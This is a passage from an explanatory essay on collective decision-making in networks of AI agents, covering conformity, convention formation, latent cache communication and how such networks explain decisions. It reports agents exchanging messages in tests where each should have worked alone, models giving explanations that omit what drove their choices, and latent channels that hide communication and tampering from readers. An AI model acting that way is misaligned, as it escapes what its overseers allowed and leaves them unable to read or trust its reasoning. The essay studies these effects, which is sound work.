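In reasoning mode, agents agreed almost unanimously on both versions, but they were usually right on the original and usually wrong on the disguised one.

To find out how much of the agreement came from discussion, Shao stopped the agents from seeing each other's messages on the original puzzle. In chat mode, 31 per cent of groups agreed fully with messages hidden, compared with 87 per cent with messages visible. Agreement on the right cards rose from 26 to 55 per cent of groups, and agreement on wrong cards rose from 5 to 32 per cent, so discussion produced about as many additional wrong agreements as right ones. In reasoning mode, 91 per cent of groups agreed with messages hidden,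 and all of them were right. With messages visible, every group agreed, but about 12 per cent agreed on a wrong answer.

Shao didn't repeat this control on the disguised puzzle, so he doesn't attribute the 74 per cent of wrong agreements there to discussion. All the agents may have misread the unfamiliar rule in the same way, the kind of shared mistake that Kim and Garg measured.

The agents agreed readily, but this did not make them less accurate on average. The members' average accuracy rose in 41 per cent of the human groups, 61 per cent of the chat groups and 85 per cent of the reasoning groups. It fell in 4 per cent of the human groups, and Shao found no evidence that it fell more often among agents. But the model was already much better than most people at the original puzzle, so an agent could recover the right answer just by dropping the belief it had been given.

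Telling each agent to stay true to its assigned person reduced full agreement from 99 to 82 per cent in chat mode and from 100 to 96 per cent in reasoning mode. Reminding each agent of its first answer at every turn did not reduce agreement further. Roles can therefore preserve some disagreement, though this alone doesn't show that they improve a group's judgement. The tendency to agree may also depend on the task. In a replay of a classroom ethics debate with only 20 people, the agents' views converged less than the people's had.

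People conform too. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants who heard several actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line repeated it about a third of the time. Psychologists distinguish between conforming because other people may know better and conforming to fit in. Groupthink, as Irving Janis described it, is mostly the second kind, because members of close-knit groups suppress their doubts for the sake of unity. Agents have no careers or friendships to protect, but they may have learned deference from human text. The agents in this experiment faced none of the social pressure Janis described, yet they agreed more than people did.

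### When the number of agents changes the choice

A group can also turn a slight preference into a firm decision when there is no right answer. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in PNAS in 2026). In each round, two randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five rounds and aren't told that they belong to a group.

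Running a language model for every choice would take too much computation in large populations. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent has only 1,365 possible memory states. Flint and colleagues obtained each model's probability of choosing either word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate the game. Smaller runs that called the models directly gave closely matching results. According to Quadir, who described the work for City St George's, University of London, the simulations covered groups of two to a million agents.

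The groups departed from their members' preferences in three ways:

- Amplification: a slight individual preference became a near-certain group choice.
- Induction: agents with no initial preference reliably settled on one of the words.
- Reversal: the group settled on the word that its members had initially disfavoured.

Single agents running on Llama 3.1 preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Four models started with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

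Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

Chance explains much of the effect of group size. Suppose each agent first chooses word A with a probability of 52 per cent. In a group of ten, A starts out behind word B about a third of the time. In a group of 10,000, this happens about once in 30,000 groups. Agents then tend to repeat words that have recently matched, so an early lead grows with each round of games. The slight preference for A therefore prevails in large groups, while chance often determines which word gets the early lead in small ones.

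A group can reverse its agents' initial preference because an agent that starts out preferring one word may lean towards the other once it remembers several games with mixed results. Small groups often settle on a word before this later tendency has much effect. Large groups stay divided for longer, so the later tendency has time to outweigh the initial one.

People form conventions in much the same way, and psychologists have run naming games with human groups. Neither people nor agents have to give in to pressure for a convention to form. But Flint and colleagues' result is about preference, since neither word was correct. The groups were also copies of a single model, and Quadir reports that the researchers next want to test groups that mix different models, as well as realistic networks.

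### Agreement among a thousand agents

Larger groups don't always agree more easily. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested whether a group of agents would all settle on the same one of two options when they had no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time saw a list of every other agent's current choice and chose again.

For nearly every model, a single number described how strongly an agent followed the majority. If m is the lead of option A, measured as A's share minus B's share, the probability of choosing A is

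P = ½ × (1 + tanh(b × m))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and b is the "majority force". Suppose 60 per cent of the agents favour A, so m is 0.2. With b = 1, the next agent has about a 60 per cent chance of choosing A, so the lead doesn't grow. With b = 3.75, the chance is 82 per cent, and the group moves quickly towards A.

Complete agreement is harder to reach in a large group because every agent must agree. Even when everyone else favours A, an agent chooses B with a probability of about e^(−2b). A group of N agents stays unanimous for long only if N times this probability is below one, so b must be above about half the natural logarithm of N. For 1,000 agents, b must be about 3.5. De Marzo and colleagues found that b also fell in most models as the list of opinions grew longer.

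Agreement became practically unreachable above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the limit was above 1,000, the largest group size tested. The paper compares these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. The comparison is loose, because Dunbar's number doesn't measure how many people can reach agreement, and human societies use institutions to make decisions in much larger groups.

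These results are compatible with those of Flint and colleagues. In Flint's naming game, an agent remembers only five games however large the group is, whereas in De Marzo's study it reads everyone's opinion. Flint's study also counted a group as settled when 98 per cent of recent pairs matched, so a group could settle despite a few dissenters. Its main finding was about which word wins, while De Marzo's was about whether all the agents can agree. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and in both, the agents' ability to agree does not show whether they can find a right answer.

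### Reading fewer messages

In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) asked how many messages an agent should read when there is a right answer. Groups of 32 agents judged over eight rounds whether a statement about the climate was true. The message capacity determined how many of the other 31 agents' messages each agent read.

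To see why a lower capacity might help, suppose 30 per cent of the agents are right, and each agent has a slight lean towards the right answer that counts as much as two messages. An agent that reads three messages will choose the right answer if at least one of them is right, so the share of agents who are right rises from 30 to 66 per cent in one round and to 96 per cent in the next. An agent that reads 31 messages needs at least 15 of them to be right. The probability of this is about 2 per cent, so the correct minority nearly disappears.

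Agents that lean towards the truth can correct a wrong majority more easily if each reads only a few messages. Some of them will happen to see a sample with more correct answers, and each agent's own lean will count for more, whereas agents that read nearly everything all see the same wrong majority. But if the agents lean towards the wrong answer, reading three messages each can reduce the share who are correct from 70 per cent to 34 per cent in one round.

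Fukushima measured the actual lean and the influence of each message by putting 31,824 single questions to Llama 3.1 8B. The more messages an agent read, the less each one influenced it. Before running any groups, he recorded a prediction based on these measurements that a wrong consensus would become impossible once agents read fewer than 6.4 messages on average.

The prediction failed. Across 1,414 runs, the right side won less than half the time from every starting point, and only 28 to 45 per cent of the time even when 24 of the 32 agents started out right. Among groups that started with a small correct minority, wrong consensus became less common as agents read fewer messages, as predicted, but it fell only from 98 to 75 per cent, far less than predicted.

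The main cause was the wording of the statements. Fukushima had measured how the agents leaned on one set of statements but tested the groups on others, where the agents leaned less towards the truth. Llama also tended to agree with whatever statement it was given, and most of the statements were false. When he reworded four false statements to deny the original claim, nearly all the agents agreed with the new, true versions. A group shown only true statements would have seemed very good at finding the truth.

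Results from another small model, Qwen3 8B, partly supported the theory. Fukushima used measurements of single agents to predict whether each group would tend towards the right answer, the wrong one, or either depending on its starting answers. He was correct in 15 of 16 conditions. For one statement, groups always reached the right answer when a minority of 12 of the 32 agents started with it. The minority needed fell from about 19 to 17 per cent of the group as agents read fewer messages, but that change is too small to establish that reading fewer messages helps a correct minority win. The larger Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear bias towards agreeing with statements, but Fukushima didn't test it in groups.

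*Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents* (Zomer and De Domenico, 2026) reports a related trade-off in a swarm of agents searching for the best value of a mathematical function. The agents tended to settle too early, and changing who communicated with whom reduced the problem but usually slowed the search.

People also read only a fraction of a long online discussion, so the same reasoning might apply to committees or juries, but nobody has measured the quantities it requires for human groups. Asch's participants could check what others said by looking at the lines themselves, an advantage Fukushima's Llama agents lacked because they judged climate statements from memory.

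### When agreement is evidence

A group's agreement supports an answer only if the group agrees on that answer more often when it's right than when it's wrong. Suppose the regulator thinks there's a 50 per cent chance that a drug causes tremors, and all its agents say it does. If they would all say so for 95 per cent of drugs that cause tremors and 5 per cent of drugs that don't, their agreement raises the probability to 95 per cent. If they would all say so for 80 per cent of drugs that don't, the probability rises only to 54 per cent.

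The amount of agreement doesn't reveal these rates. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected by asking a model the same questions 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Agreement had a weak to moderate positive correlation with accuracy under every condition.

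GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. Ding also found that smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than their general preferences for certain options would predict. So a second opinion from another company's model helps less than it appears to.

The regulator can estimate the rates by running the same network on older drugs whose effects doctors already know. These tests should include drugs that don't cause tremors but are taken by people old enough to have them anyway. The tests should also closely resemble the real task, since when Shao's agents agreed, they were right 88 per cent of the time on one version of a puzzle and 25 per cent on another.

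The regulator should also record what each agent concludes before it reads any messages. If 400 of the 500 reach the same conclusion from different reports, their agreement is stronger evidence than if three reach it and the rest follow them. Agents can still agree at this stage because they share a mistake, so the regulator should vary the question as well. It could ask half the groups whether the drug causes tremors and the other half whether it's free of them. If both halves answer yes, the agents are following the wording.

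Finally, the regulator could start some groups with confident posts that blame old age and others with posts that blame the drug. If both sets of groups reach the same conclusion, they are not just copying the first post. If that conclusion also changes when the regulator swaps in reports on a harmless drug, the agents are probably using the reports.

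## How a network's decisions differ from one person's

Some differences between a network and a person arise because the network has many members, so a human organisation shares them. Others arise because the network is software, so a single agent has them too. The rest come from how engineers currently build agents, and could disappear. The last column of the table gives the main cause of each difference.

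| Property | One person | Human organisation | Network of agents | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | One stream at a time | Many people, one stream each | Many agents, each with its own context window | Being many |
| Reading speed | About 4 words a second | The same for each member | Thousands of words a second for each agent | Software |
| Stored memory | Partial, rebuilt at each recall | Shared files and personal memories | Exact files that every agent can open | Software |
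| Copying a member | Impossible | Months of hiring and training | Fast, and the copy keeps the member's history | Software |
| Merging what members learned | One brain already holds it | Teaching and documents | Easy for notes, hard for weights | Being many and present engineering |
| Learning during a task | The brain keeps changing | Members learn and rules change | Weights usually stay fixed | Present engineering |
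| Internal communication | Dense, fast nerve links | Speech and writing | Mostly short texts | Being many and present engineering |
| Knowledge at one moment | Mostly shared across the brain | Differs between members | Differs between agents | Being many |
| Fatigue and bodily stakes | Both | Members have both | Neither | Software |
| Account of a decision | One account, often inaccurate | Minutes and several accounts | A record too long for any member to take in | Being many |

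### Attention, speed and fatigue

When one person reads a regulator's reports, everything she has read can affect what she notices next. If the fortieth report mentions a tremor, she may remember a similar remark in the third. When two agents hold those two reports, nothing connects the remarks until one agent sends a message. An organisation with 500 clerks has the same problem. A single agent is more like the person reading alone, because its model can relate each new token to everything else in the context window.

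Hemmatian and colleagues describe human attention as narrow and easily tired, but flexible and good at spotting anomalies. They describe AI attention as parallel and tireless, but prone to false alarms and weak at handling "unknown unknowns", or possibilities nobody anticipated. Adding copies of a model widens its attention but doesn't fix this weakness.

At the speeds Zarov and colleagues assumed, an agent reads about 2,800 times as fast as Brysbaert's average reader and writes 19 times as fast as Zheng and Meister's expert typist. A single agent has this advantage too. A network adds to it only as far as the work divides, which Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, expresses as

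maximum speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that agents can do at the same time and s is the number of agents. With five agents, the limit is 3.6 if p is 0.9, 1.7 if p is 0.5 and 1.2 if p is 0.2. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the law on teams of up to five agents that each had to complete 20 programming subtasks. The teams gained most when the subtasks were independent and almost nothing when most of them depended on earlier ones. Even on the independent subtasks, teams running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash tended to fall short of the limit.

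People also tire. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. An agent doesn't tire, but Shen and colleagues found that its context window fills with material it no longer needs, which can make its work worse. The regulator can replace such an agent with a fresh copy.

A doctor who approves a drug may worry about her patients and her reputation, which could make her recheck the evidence or be too cautious. An agent has no body to injure or career to lose. Its only substitutes for these worries are those its training and instructions supply, such as a penalty for missing a side effect.

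### Memory and learning

People partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it. In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, 32 per cent of the first group and 14 per cent of the second remembered broken glass, although the film showed none.

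Every agent that opens a stored report gets exactly the same words each time. But a model reconstructs the knowledge in its weights, and it can invent a plausible detail much as Loftus and Palmer's students did. An exact file also doesn't help if no agent knows to open it.

A doctor's brain changes with experience, so one who has seen 200 tremor cases may recognise the next more quickly. An agent's weights usually stay fixed during a task. It can learn from examples in its context window, but it loses them when the session ends unless it keeps notes. Developers could update the weights as the agent works, but they would have to make sure that learning about tremors didn't damage its other abilities, and test it again after each change. But fixed weights make the agent's standards less likely to drift, because it reads the last report with the same weights as the first.

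### Copying and merging agents

To copy an agent, a program needs its weights, the contents of its context window and its files. Suppose one of the regulator's agents has spent an hour studying dosage records. The regulator can make a hundred copies that all start with its findings, then have one assume that high doses cause the tremors and another assume that age does.

A network can also return an agent to its state before it read a colleague's confident post and ask for its judgement again, which is impossible with a person. Comparing the two judgements shows how much the post influenced the agent.

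Hemmatian and colleagues warn that a few nearly identical agents can multiply across a network and reduce its diversity unnoticed, which they say has no counterpart in human groups. For example, if an agent misreads a dosage table and is then copied a hundred times, every copy starts with the same mistake.

Merging is harder than copying. If each of the hundred copies writes 50,000 tokens of notes, the total is five million tokens, or five full context windows, so the agents have to search or summarise the notes.

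During training, developers routinely combine what many machines learn into one set of weights. Each machine starts with a copy of the same weights, processes different text and calculates a small adjustment. All the machines then apply the combined adjustment before they continue. This works because their weights stay identical. Two copies that learned separately for a month would be much harder to combine. If one had raised a weight by 0.4 and the other had lowered it by 0.4, averaging would cancel both changes, even if each had been useful alongside that copy's other changes.

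In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) improved accuracy by averaging models, but those models had all started from the same weights and trained on the same task. Models trained from different random starting weights are harder still to average, because they may store similar knowledge in different places. A unit that responds to tremors in one model may respond to nausea in another, and averaging would mix the two responses. Better methods may solve some of these problems, so at least part of the difficulty comes from the limits of current methods.

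### The brain as a distributed system

A person is arguably also a network. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and no single neuron contains the person's decision. The brain differs from a network of agents mainly in how its parts communicate.

About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain through a bundle called the corpus callosum. If each fibre carried only one bit a second, the bundle would carry 200 million bits a second. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second sends fewer than 200 bits a second, if English text carries about one bit per character, as Zheng and Meister estimate. The bundle would therefore carry about a million times as much, though this comparison is very rough because it sets an assumed nerve capacity against the information content of text.

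Agents also communicate more slowly than the areas of a person's brain. Signals between brain areas take a small fraction of a second, so the areas can influence each other many times before the person settles on an answer. An agent needs four seconds to write a 200-token message, and it often finishes a line of thought before it sends anything. The other agents then receive a conclusion with a few reasons, but their input might have been more useful while the first agent was still weighing the evidence.

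Agents on separate machines will always have some delay between them. But they don't have to communicate in sentences, and researchers have begun to test alternatives.

### Sending internal states instead of text

Each layer of a model turns every token it reads into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The layer also stores two lists for each token, a key and a value. The keys help the model determine which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one, and the values contain the information it takes from those tokens. Together they form the key-value cache, or KV cache, which saves the model from processing the earlier text again. The final hidden state determines how likely each token is to come next.

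Liu (2026) points out in *Beyond tokens* that a token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each can hold about 131,000 bits. If an agent writes "harmless" when it was almost as likely to write "serious", another agent that sees only the word can't tell how close the choice was.

More capacity doesn't necessarily mean more useful information, though. The agent could say in a few more words that it was unsure. The model calculates its hidden states from text it has read. By the inequality that Tran and Kiela use, those states can't contain more information about the answer than the text and the model's weights do. Sending them may still save the receiver a lot of work, because the sender has already processed the text.

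*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) summarises the main kinds of internal state that researchers have tried sending between agents. One method, CIPHER, sends a weighted average of the vectors for possible tokens, so a close second choice still has some effect. Others send hidden states or the KV cache.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, had two models read the same question. A small trained network, the fuser, translated one model's cache into a form the other could use and combined the two caches. A trained switch at each layer controlled whether the combined cache was used. The receiving model, Qwen3-0.6B, then answered from the combined cache, with its own weights unchanged.

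The table shows its average score on four multiple-choice tests, calculated from Fu and colleagues' results. The other model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, except in the fourth row.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver with a text message from the other model | 42.6% |
| Receiver alone, after further training | 41.5% |
| Receiver with the cache of an identical copy | 46.4% |
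| Receiver with the other model's cache | 48.0% |

Sending the cache scored 5.4 points higher than sending text. It was also faster. On one test, the sender took 1.3 seconds to write its text message, while the fuser took 0.09 seconds. But the fuser had trained on 500,000 examples, while the models that exchanged text had no extra training. Compared with a receiver that also had further training, using the other model's cache added 6.4 points, and using a cache from the receiver's own copy added 4.9. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on a second model with different knowledge.

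Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* with LatentMAS, a system whose agents also reason without words. An agent feeds its final hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a token, and usually does this 40 to 80 times. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent, which continues from there. Only the last agent writes text. All the agents run on the same model, so the system needs no fuser.

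On nine benchmarks, LatentMAS did 2.8 per cent better on average than teams that worked in a chain and exchanged text, and 4.6 per cent better than teams of specialists with a summariser. It was about four times as fast as either. Zou and colleagues estimated, on theoretical grounds, that hidden states can be 471 times as efficient as text for the largest model they tested, so the improvement in accuracy is small by comparison. On one set of 30 competition problems, a typical gain of 3.4 points meant one more correct answer.

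LatentMAS scored about 14 per cent higher on average than a single model, but their budgets weren't matched. With the largest model, the single agent was faster on five of the six general tests.

### Does the receiver use what the sender knows?

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested this by replacing messages in LatentMAS. The receiver got either no message, the right message, or a message of similar length that the sender had produced for a different question. If the receiver used the content, a message for a different question shouldn't have helped it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no message.

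| Model and test | Right message | Message about another question | Difference due to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

In the last row, a message about the wrong problem still gave the receiver most of the benefit. A message, whatever it contains, might change how the receiver reasons, for instance by making it work longer. Oddly, a message this receiver produced for itself about the right problem didn't help at all. The tests used only 40 to 100 questions each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Zhang and Emu show that a higher score isn't enough to establish that one agent has learned something from another.

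Internal states are also hard to pass between different kinds of model. Qwen3 reads "unbelievable" as one token, while Ministral-3 splits it into three, so even the positions in their caches don't match. In *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs*, Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026) matched the tokens by where they end in the text and used fixed formulas to convert one model's cache for another. In 22 of 24 comparisons on long documents, the receiving model did worse with a converted cache than when it read the text itself. But with 32,000 tokens of text, the converted cache let the receiver in one pair of models start answering 10.7 times sooner.

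Yun and colleagues also used HiddenBench, in which agents have to share their private facts to find the right answer. Average accuracy rose from 11.5 per cent before communication to 30.6 per cent when agents exchanged caches and 29.2 per cent when they exchanged text. The richer channel, caches, evidently didn't solve the problem, perhaps because agents still have to recognise which of their facts matter.

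Large networks face further obstacles:

- Some methods need a separately trained converter for each pair of models. Ten different models could need 90, counting both directions. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method without training, but only some pairs of models have the matching structure it uses.
- Some newer models keep other kinds of internal state as well, so sending the KV cache alone no longer passes on everything, as *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes.
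- A cache takes up far more space than the text it comes from. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, it takes about 131 kilobytes per token, so a 500-token summary grows from about 2 kilobytes to 66 megabytes.

According to Liu, sending a state saves time only if preparing, sending and inserting it takes less time than the reading and writing it avoids. Each of the regulator's agents has 133,000 tokens of reports. For a model of that size, the cache would take 14 seconds to send at ten gigabits a second, while another agent could read the text in about nine seconds at the speed Zarov and colleagues assumed. Sending the cache would therefore be slower, although it could still save time within one machine or when it replaces text that an agent would have to write slowly. Researchers are also making caches smaller. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that keeps only 10 to 20 per cent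 of the token positions.

The results so far give good reason to think that sharing internal states can make small teams of agents faster. These results come from fairly small models and short chains of agents, so they don't show that hundreds of agents could work together as closely as the parts of a brain.

### Deciding on different states of knowledge

Mieczkowski and colleagues compare a team of agents to a distributed computer system, in which the machines have separate memories and no shared clock. The agents work at the same time, each from its own context window, so one may act on information that another has already corrected.

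Suppose an agent posts at 10:00 that twelve patients with tremors took a double dose. At 10:02, another agent that hasn't opened the post attributes a tremor to old age. At 10:05, the first agent finds that six of the twelve reports describe the same patient and corrects its post. A third agent, which read only the original post, then recommends a lower dose. Each agent acts reasonably on what it knows, but at 10:06 the network has no single view of the evidence.

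Information also takes time to spread through a network. In *AgentsNet* (2025), a test of coordination, agents exchange messages in rounds, only with their immediate neighbours. If 100 agents formed a ring, a fact would take 50 rounds to reach the agent on the opposite side. If they could all message each other, one round would be enough, but each agent might have to read 99 messages.

A person can also hold contradictory beliefs, or forget to revise a conclusion when a fact changes. But once she knows about the duplicate reports, she can use that knowledge without first sending it to another part of herself. A company is more like the network, since a branch office may keep following old instructions for days after they change.

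Better engineering can reduce the problem. The regulator could stop all new posts at 11:00, give every agent the same corrected list, and only then ask for recommendations. This would delay the decision, and it might exclude something important that an agent still reading reports would have found by 11:05. The designer has to choose between waiting until every agent has the same information and acting before then.

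### Explaining a decision

Suppose a network concludes that a drug causes tremors, and a doctor asks why. One agent may have posted about a tremor that another would have left out. A third may have changed its mind after reading that post, and a fourth may have found more cases by searching for "shaking" instead of "tremor". The conclusion may depend on thousands of such steps, and no agent saw all of them.

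The record of a network's work can be enormous. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced on the Navier–Stokes problem would fill 130,000 context windows of a million tokens each. A person reading day and night at average speed would need about 780 years to read them all.

An orchestrator can give a better overview than most members. *InconLens* (2026) notes that the orchestrator in a centralised system follows the progress of the whole task, and that its messages summarise intermediate states and changes of strategy. For example, it can report that it lowered the estimated risk after worker 12 found duplicate reports. But if worker 40 left out a tremor without giving a reason, the orchestrator can't report or explain the omission.

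People often don't know their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review of the evidence, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study of theirs in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, no one mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about what would plausibly cause it, instead of observing what did.

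Split-brain patients are a more dramatic example. Surgeons had cut their corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy, so each half of the brain could receive information that the other lacked. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. When he then chose related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which had no information about the snow, apparently made up a reason.

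An orchestrator that explains a worker's choice from summaries may give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the choice. A single agent can also be wrong about why it made a choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

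The objection is therefore right that a network shouldn't have to meet a standard of self-knowledge that people don't reach, but it doesn't remove the whole difference. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking about while they do a task, even if they are poor at explaining its causes afterwards. A doctor can usually say which reports she considered and which doubts she had because they all went through one stream of thought, whereas a network has no such stream for any member to report on.

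A network has a different advantage in that it can keep a full record of a decision and run it again. Zhang and Emu found that repeating a run with identical settings gave exactly the same output, so they could change one message and see the effect. The regulator could rerun its decision without the post about double doses and check whether the conclusion changes, a test that nobody can run on a person or a committee.

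For a large network, the regulator would also have to reproduce the order in which messages arrived. It couldn't test millions of messages one by one, and removing a single message might have no effect if another contains the same fact. But it could remove all the messages about dosage together, or all the work of one group of agents.

If agents exchange internal states, the record is also harder to read. Liu cites evidence that checking only the visible text can miss tampering with a cache. Zou and colleagues added a debugging mode that turns an agent's internal reasoning into text. This should help people find errors, though the text might leave out something that influenced the decision. Teams of agents that communicate in words are slower, but people can read any of their messages.

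### Framing and order effects

Despite these differences, agents share some human habits of judgement. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the certain option as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average result, but only 22 per cent chose it when they described it as leaving 400 people to die. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Binz and Schulz also found a framing effect in a language model, whose preferences changed when they described a choice as a loss instead of a gain.

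Fukushima's agents tended to agree with whatever statement they received, as people tend to do in surveys. Models that judge other models' answers favour those in certain positions, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured goods in certain positions. Hemmatian and colleagues report that a committed minority of about a quarter can overturn an established convention in a group of people, and that populations of agents behave in almost the same way.

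Models may have inherited some of these habits from the human writing they learn from. This is plausible for framing, because people write differently about lives saved and lives lost. Other similarities may have different causes. Many models make poor use of the middle of a long text, much as people tend to remember the first and last items on a list, but the model's design could produce this pattern even if human memory worked differently. Training a model on people's approval could also make it more agreeable than the text it learned from.

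These habits need different remedies in a network. A doctor who has judged a drug after reading the reports in one order can't forget them and start again. The regulator can show the worst reports first to one fresh copy of an agent and the mildest first to another. If copies with identical instructions usually agree but these two reach different verdicts, the order probably influenced them. The comparison won't reveal a bias that all the copies share.

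## Is a network one mind, an organisation or a crowd?

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages during tests in which each should have worked alone. Commentators have compared them to a single mind, a tribe and a company, while others describe such groups as separate agents that only affect one another. These descriptions lead to different expectations. A single mind would pursue one set of aims and try to keep its beliefs consistent. An organisation would have roles, rules and records that outlast its members. A crowd would have none of these, and its behaviour would change whenever its members' incentives did.

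### One mind

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who founded a nonprofit that calls for a moratorium on AI development, compares a swarm of agents to a bee colony in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*. He says that bees all work for the benefit of the hive and "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". Bees divide up their tasks without orders from the queen, so a group can be one mind in this sense without a leader.

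A human mind may also consist of many parts. In 1986, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that intelligence arises when many small processes join together in the right ways (Ananthaswamy, 2026, *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*). He also called these processes agents, but his were so simple that they needed no thought. If he was right, a network can have many members and still be one mind. But an AI agent can already reason through a whole task alone, so we don't need a collective mind to explain its intelligence.

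Two copies of one model can hold contradictory views until a message passes between them, because each copy works from its own context window. This counts against calling them one mind, although sharing all their weights might seem to give them a better claim than bees.

None of these comparisons requires consciousness. The complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli uses the term "collective cognition" for what the parts of a system can know and do together. In *AI: the swarm is here*, he says it doesn't require the agents or the system as a whole to be conscious.

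### A tribe or a company

Michael Morris, who studies how groups form norms and trust, thinks the agents in the July incident were a tribe. In a swarm, as Morris (2026) explains in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, each member reacts to its neighbours, without any leadership or shared script. A tribe has a common stock of knowledge, which he says people built up in three steps:

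- They imitated their peers, which created norms for working together.
- They copied members with prestige, which created shared ideals and a willingness to make sacrifices for the group.
- They tried to preserve the ways of the past, which created institutions that lasted longer than any member.

Morris sees signs of one mind, an organisation and a crowd all emerging among OpenAI's agents within days. He considers this a much more powerful kind of collective intelligence than that of a swarm.

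Economists who study organisations start with the more practical problem of how to arrange work when communication takes time. In Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's 1972 theory of teams, all the members want the same outcome but know different things, so somebody has to decide who should tell what to whom. The regulator's 500 agents are in this position. A hierarchy can reduce communication. In a flat team of nine, 36 pairs might need to talk, but a manager with eight subordinates needs only eight links. Luis Garicano added another reason for hierarchy in 2000. If workers handle common problems themselves and pass only unusual ones upward, the few people with rare knowledge don't spend time on routine work.

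This theory doesn't depend on loyalty or a shared history, so a group can be an organisation without being a tribe. Economists also study conflicts of interest between employees and their employer. Agents trained to pursue one shared reward may have fewer such conflicts, but they still use time and tokens to send messages.

### A crowd without common rules

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) describe something closer to a crowd. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. Next time, fewer captains may turn back. Agents built by different companies could face the same choice, but without the laws and reputations that restrain people.

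They call a population of agents an "unruly swarm" if making each agent behave well on its own isn't enough to make the group's behaviour predictable. They expect such swarms because well-behaved agents may still behave badly as a group, and because any real environment will include some agents that were never well behaved. They therefore want developers to put as much effort into the conditions under which agents interact as into training each model.

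A crowd can still produce good answers. Christian List, a philosopher who helped develop the theory of group agency, gives an example in *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms*, by Franklin and Rachman (2026). In the 1990s, Nicholas Miller created an imaginary student who gave the class's most common answer to each multiple-choice question. This student did much better than the average real student, but it was only a way of counting answers and had no goals.

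According to List, an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A crowd moving through a public square doesn't meet these conditions, but a suitably organised group, such as a corporation, can.

### Majorities that contradict each other

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that such a group can also hold judgements that don't reduce to its members' judgements on the same question. Suppose the regulator will print a warning only if a drug causes tremors (P) and the tremors continue after patients stop taking it (Q). Three agents study the evidence and vote on each claim.

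| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
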